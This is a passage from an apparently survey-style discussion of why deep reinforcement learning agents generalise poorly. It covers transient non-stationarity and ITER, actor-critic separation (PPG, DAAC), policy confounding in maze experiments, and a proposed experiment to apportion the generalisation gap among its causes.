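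A fixed policy without memory is easier to verify, because it always responds to the same observation in the same way. An RMA policy can respond differently depending on the previous 50 states and actions, which amount to 2,100 numbers. A tester can simplify this by checking the policy over the possible values of the eight numbers in ẑ, since the older history affects the action only through them. This would also show what happens when the estimate is wrong. Even a fixed policy needs testing in many contexts, though, and when a motor may run in either direction, those tests would only confirm that no fixed policy is good enough.

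## Whether the gap comes from features or from how the agent learns

The survey's third group of methods is based on the idea that part of the generalisation gap arises because a reinforcement learning agent collects its own data and learns from targets that change as it improves. If so, widening the range of training contexts or adding an invariance loss does not directly address this cause.

Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe three things that change during training. As the policy improves, the agent reaches states it has never seen. Its expected return from each state also changes, because it acts differently from there on. Many algorithms train the network to predict this return using a target computed partly from the network's own estimate for the next state, so the target keeps changing even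 while the policy stays the same.

### Traces of early training

Changing how a reinforcement learning agent trains also changes the data it collects, so the effect of the training change is hard to isolate. Igl and colleagues therefore began with image classification. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for 2,500 passes through the data. In three of the four conditions, they corrupted the data at the start and gradually removed the corruption over the first 1,000 passes. The last 1,500 passes used the full, correct data in every condition.

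| Data at the start | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, redrawn at every pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels, fixed until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small part of the data | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All four networks had the same final training pictures and the same test pictures, so the differences in test error come from their earlier training. The condition with the highest test error is the one most like the training of an agent that at first sees only the beginning of each level.

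Igl and colleagues suggest that a network keeps old features if they are useful enough, even when better ones are available. To test this, they varied the share of correct data in a first phase of training and then switched to the full data. First-phase features that supported an accuracy of only about 30% did little lasting harm. Features that supported about 60% lowered the final test accuracy markedly, presumably because the network kept using them.

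The damaged networks still gave good answers on the training pictures. When a fresh network learned to copy those answers, without seeing the true labels, it recovered the test accuracy of normal training. Igl and colleagues built their method, ITER, on this result:

1. The agent trains for a while with PPO.
2. A student network with new random weights learns from the same batches of data as the agent. It copies the agent's action probabilities and predicted returns, and also learns from reward. The weight on copying falls gradually to zero.
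3. The student replaces the agent, and a new student begins.

On six Procgen games with 500 training levels each, ITER raised the average test return of PPO agents that already used weight decay. It also improved the information bottleneck method IBAC-SNI, so standard regularisation had not removed the problem. In Climber, the test return rose without any improvement in training, as one would expect if the student had learned better features for the same behaviour.

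The Procgen result is weaker evidence about the cause than the CIFAR-10 experiment. Igl and colleagues acknowledge that copying a network into a fresh one of the same design can improve test accuracy even when the data have never changed, so some of ITER's benefit may come from the copying itself. They also chose games in which PPO had a fairly large gap, so the average gain over all sixteen games could be smaller.

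### Keeping return prediction out of the policy

Predicting returns can harm a policy even if the targets never change. As the two Ninja levels showed, the prediction may require the network to recognise an individual level, and a policy that shares the network can come to rely on the details that identify that level. Simply giving the policy its own network does not work on Procgen. Raileanu and Fergus point to earlier results in which this made training drastically worse, and many games showed no progress. The policy's own learning signal is sparse and noisy, so its network needs another task to help it learn useful visual features.

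Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, use two networks but let the policy learn from return prediction at set times. In the main phase, one network learns to act and the other to predict returns. After several rounds, an auxiliary phase trains the policy network to minimise

½(V_π(s) − V_target)² + β · D_KL(π_old ‖ π)

where V_π is a return prediction from an extra output of the policy network. The first term teaches the network features that help to predict returns, and the second keeps its action probabilities close to what they were. The method, PPG, was meant to speed up learning, and it did so in nearly every Procgen game. A version with a single network did almost as well by blocking the influence of return prediction on the shared features during the main phase. Separate networks are therefore not essential to the gain in speed.

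DAAC, which is IDAAC without its penalty on information about time, never trains the policy network to predict returns. The policy network predicts the advantage instead:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage is the difference between the return after taking action a in state s and the return the policy usually gets from s. Suppose the goal in Ninja is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.99. The opening position is worth about 7.9 in the level that takes 24 steps and 6.1 in the one that takes 50. The best move has an advantage of about zero in both levels, and a wasted step lowers the return by only 0.08 in the first and 0.06 in the second, so training the network to predict the advantage does little to make it distinguish the levels. The advantage sometimes depends more on level length, though. A fatal first move would lose the full 7.9 or 6.1. Raileanu and Fergus concede that they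 have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage helps.

Their Procgen results, with PPO's score set to 100, fit the explanation well.

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |

PPG did better in training and DAAC did better in the test, both by more than the spread between runs (about 6). This would be expected if predicting returns teaches the policy network features that are useful mainly in the training levels. The two methods differ in other ways, but further tests on four games also support this explanation. DAAC's test scores fell when its policy network predicted returns instead of advantages, and also when one network predicted both.

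Raileanu and Fergus also offer less convincing evidence. They trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that those with larger errors in predicting returns did better in the test. But adding levels makes returns harder to predict and also improves generalisation for other reasons, so the correlation would probably appear even if return prediction did no harm.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the features directly. When they gave PPO separate networks on Procgen, the policy's features contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was in. The features of the network that predicts returns contained 35% more. They also prove a bound for test levels from the same distribution as the training levels:

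gap ≤ √(2D² · I(Z; L) / n)

Here n is the number of training levels, I(Z; L) is the information that the policy's features Z contain about the level L, and D sets the scale of the returns. Reducing I(Z; L) by 20% lowers the bound by about 11%, because √0.8 is about 0.89, but the real gap may shrink by more or less.

They also found that the policy's features contained 37% more information about returns after the separation, which complicates the explanation. Information about returns is therefore not harmful in itself. The harm seems to come from details that identify a level, which are the kind of unstable features that invariance methods try to remove. The way the agent learns makes the policy more likely to use them.

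### Habits that hold only on the usual route

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows that an agent can also create an unstable feature through its own behaviour. In the paper's Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It has a memory and should remember the signal. But once it has learned to take the upper path after one colour and the lower path after the other, it can infer the right goal from its location alone. It can then forget the signal and still earn the highest possible return.

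The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed the agent from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO could no longer choose the correct goal. Their return in the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as they settled on fixed routes. The ice changed the dynamics, but it only forced the agents into positions they could have reached in the original maze.

Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. Formally, a policy confounds a representation Φ if, for some state s and action a,

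R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same inequality holds for the prediction of the next state. The left side is the reward in the states that the policy actually visits. On the right, "do" means setting the features to the same values while allowing every state that matches them, visited or not. If the feature is "at the green goal", the left side is +1, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. The right side can be +1 or −1, because the signal could have been either colour.

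Location is therefore a stable feature only along the agent's usual routes. Comparing training contexts would not reveal the problem, because location and the correct goal agree in every episode. Adding mazes would not help either if the agent developed similar habits in each. Similarly, the timer in Sonic indicates the agent's position only if the agent always plays the level the same way.

Deviating from the route provides the missing information, as mazes with a wrong marker did in the earlier example. But if deviations are rare, the agent has little incentive to remember the signal.

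The experiments support this reasoning. DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, performed optimally in both versions of the maze when the store held 100,000 steps. When it held only the latest 10,000, DQN's return on the ice declined unless the agent kept taking random actions 10% of the time. PPO also kept its performance on the ice when random actions replaced 20% of its own during training. Adding random actions was not enough in Key2Door, a corridor where the agent must fetch a key before going to a door. Random actions can also be dangerous outside a simulator, and too many of them change which policy is best. The experiments used small grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues do not claim to know how common the problem is in realistic tasks.

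In a follow-up, Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that learning from advantages weakens such habits. If the features merge several situations, the advantage equals

(1 − P) × (Q − Q̃)

where P is the share of those cases that consist of this particular state and action, Q is their expected return and Q̃ is the average return of the other cases. For a habit that accounts for 99% of cases the multiplier is 0.01, so the habit stops reinforcing itself. In three simple environments, agents trained with advantages coped with deviations and agents trained with Q-values did not. However, PPO normally uses advantages too, and it failed in the earlier experiments. Suau finds that the batch size and the way an algorithm rescales advantages can strongly affect what the agent learns, which may explain the difference.

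Exploration could help in new contexts for the same reason, since a position off the usual route in one level may resemble one the agent must pass through in another. Weltevrede and colleagues cite *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) among the evidence that more diverse training data affect performance in unseen contexts. In their own Four Rooms experiment, students generalised better when an exploring policy had supplied more varied states from the same 200 layouts.

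### Learning from recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded experience, so the agent no longer chooses its data. Kirk and colleagues proposed measuring generalisation by training on recordings from 200 Procgen levels and testing on the full distribution. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions, which also removes the changing targets. According to Weltevrede and colleagues, a 2024 comparison by Mediratta and colleagues suggests that behaviour cloning generalises about as well as the best offline reinforcement learning methods.

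This is hard to interpret as evidence about changing targets. Cloning avoids them but also ignores rewards, so the benefit of fixed targets could offset the loss of reward information. A fixed dataset doesn't remove habits either, because recordings of a skilled agent mostly follow that agent's usual routes. Weltevrede and colleagues' cloned policies also benefited from more varied data when the recorded actions were good, so diversity matters even when the agent does not collect the data.

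### Dividing the gap between the causes

To measure how much each cause contributes, an experiment would have to change one while holding the others fixed. Mazes would suit this because a program can calculate the best action in every position. Researchers could train an ordinary agent on 200 mazes, then train three new networks to reproduce the best actions in different sets of positions.

| Policy | Training positions | Cause removed, compared with the row above |
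|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Whatever it meets while learning | |
| Fresh network 1 | The agent's final routes in the 200 mazes | Changing data and targets |
| Fresh network 2 | All parts of the same 200 mazes | Narrow routes |
| Fresh network 3 | All parts of many more mazes | Too few contexts |

All four policies would need the same architecture and nearly the same return in the 200 mazes. The three fresh networks would also need the same number of training positions and updates. Because these networks learn from correct actions and not from another network's probabilities, their results would not be complicated by the benefit of copying, as ITER's are. Training a version of the first fresh network to predict returns as well would show how much of the harm comes from predicting returns.

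Even this experiment might not divide the gap between the causes in only one way. In Key2Door, the agent always starts near the key in training, so it always has the key by the time it approaches the door. In the test, it starts near the door without the key. DQN succeeded in the test without any change to the training contexts because its stored experience was varied enough. PPO would presumably have succeeded too if some training episodes had started near the door. If either remedy alone closes the whole gap, each cause accounts for 100% of it, and the shares add up to 200%.
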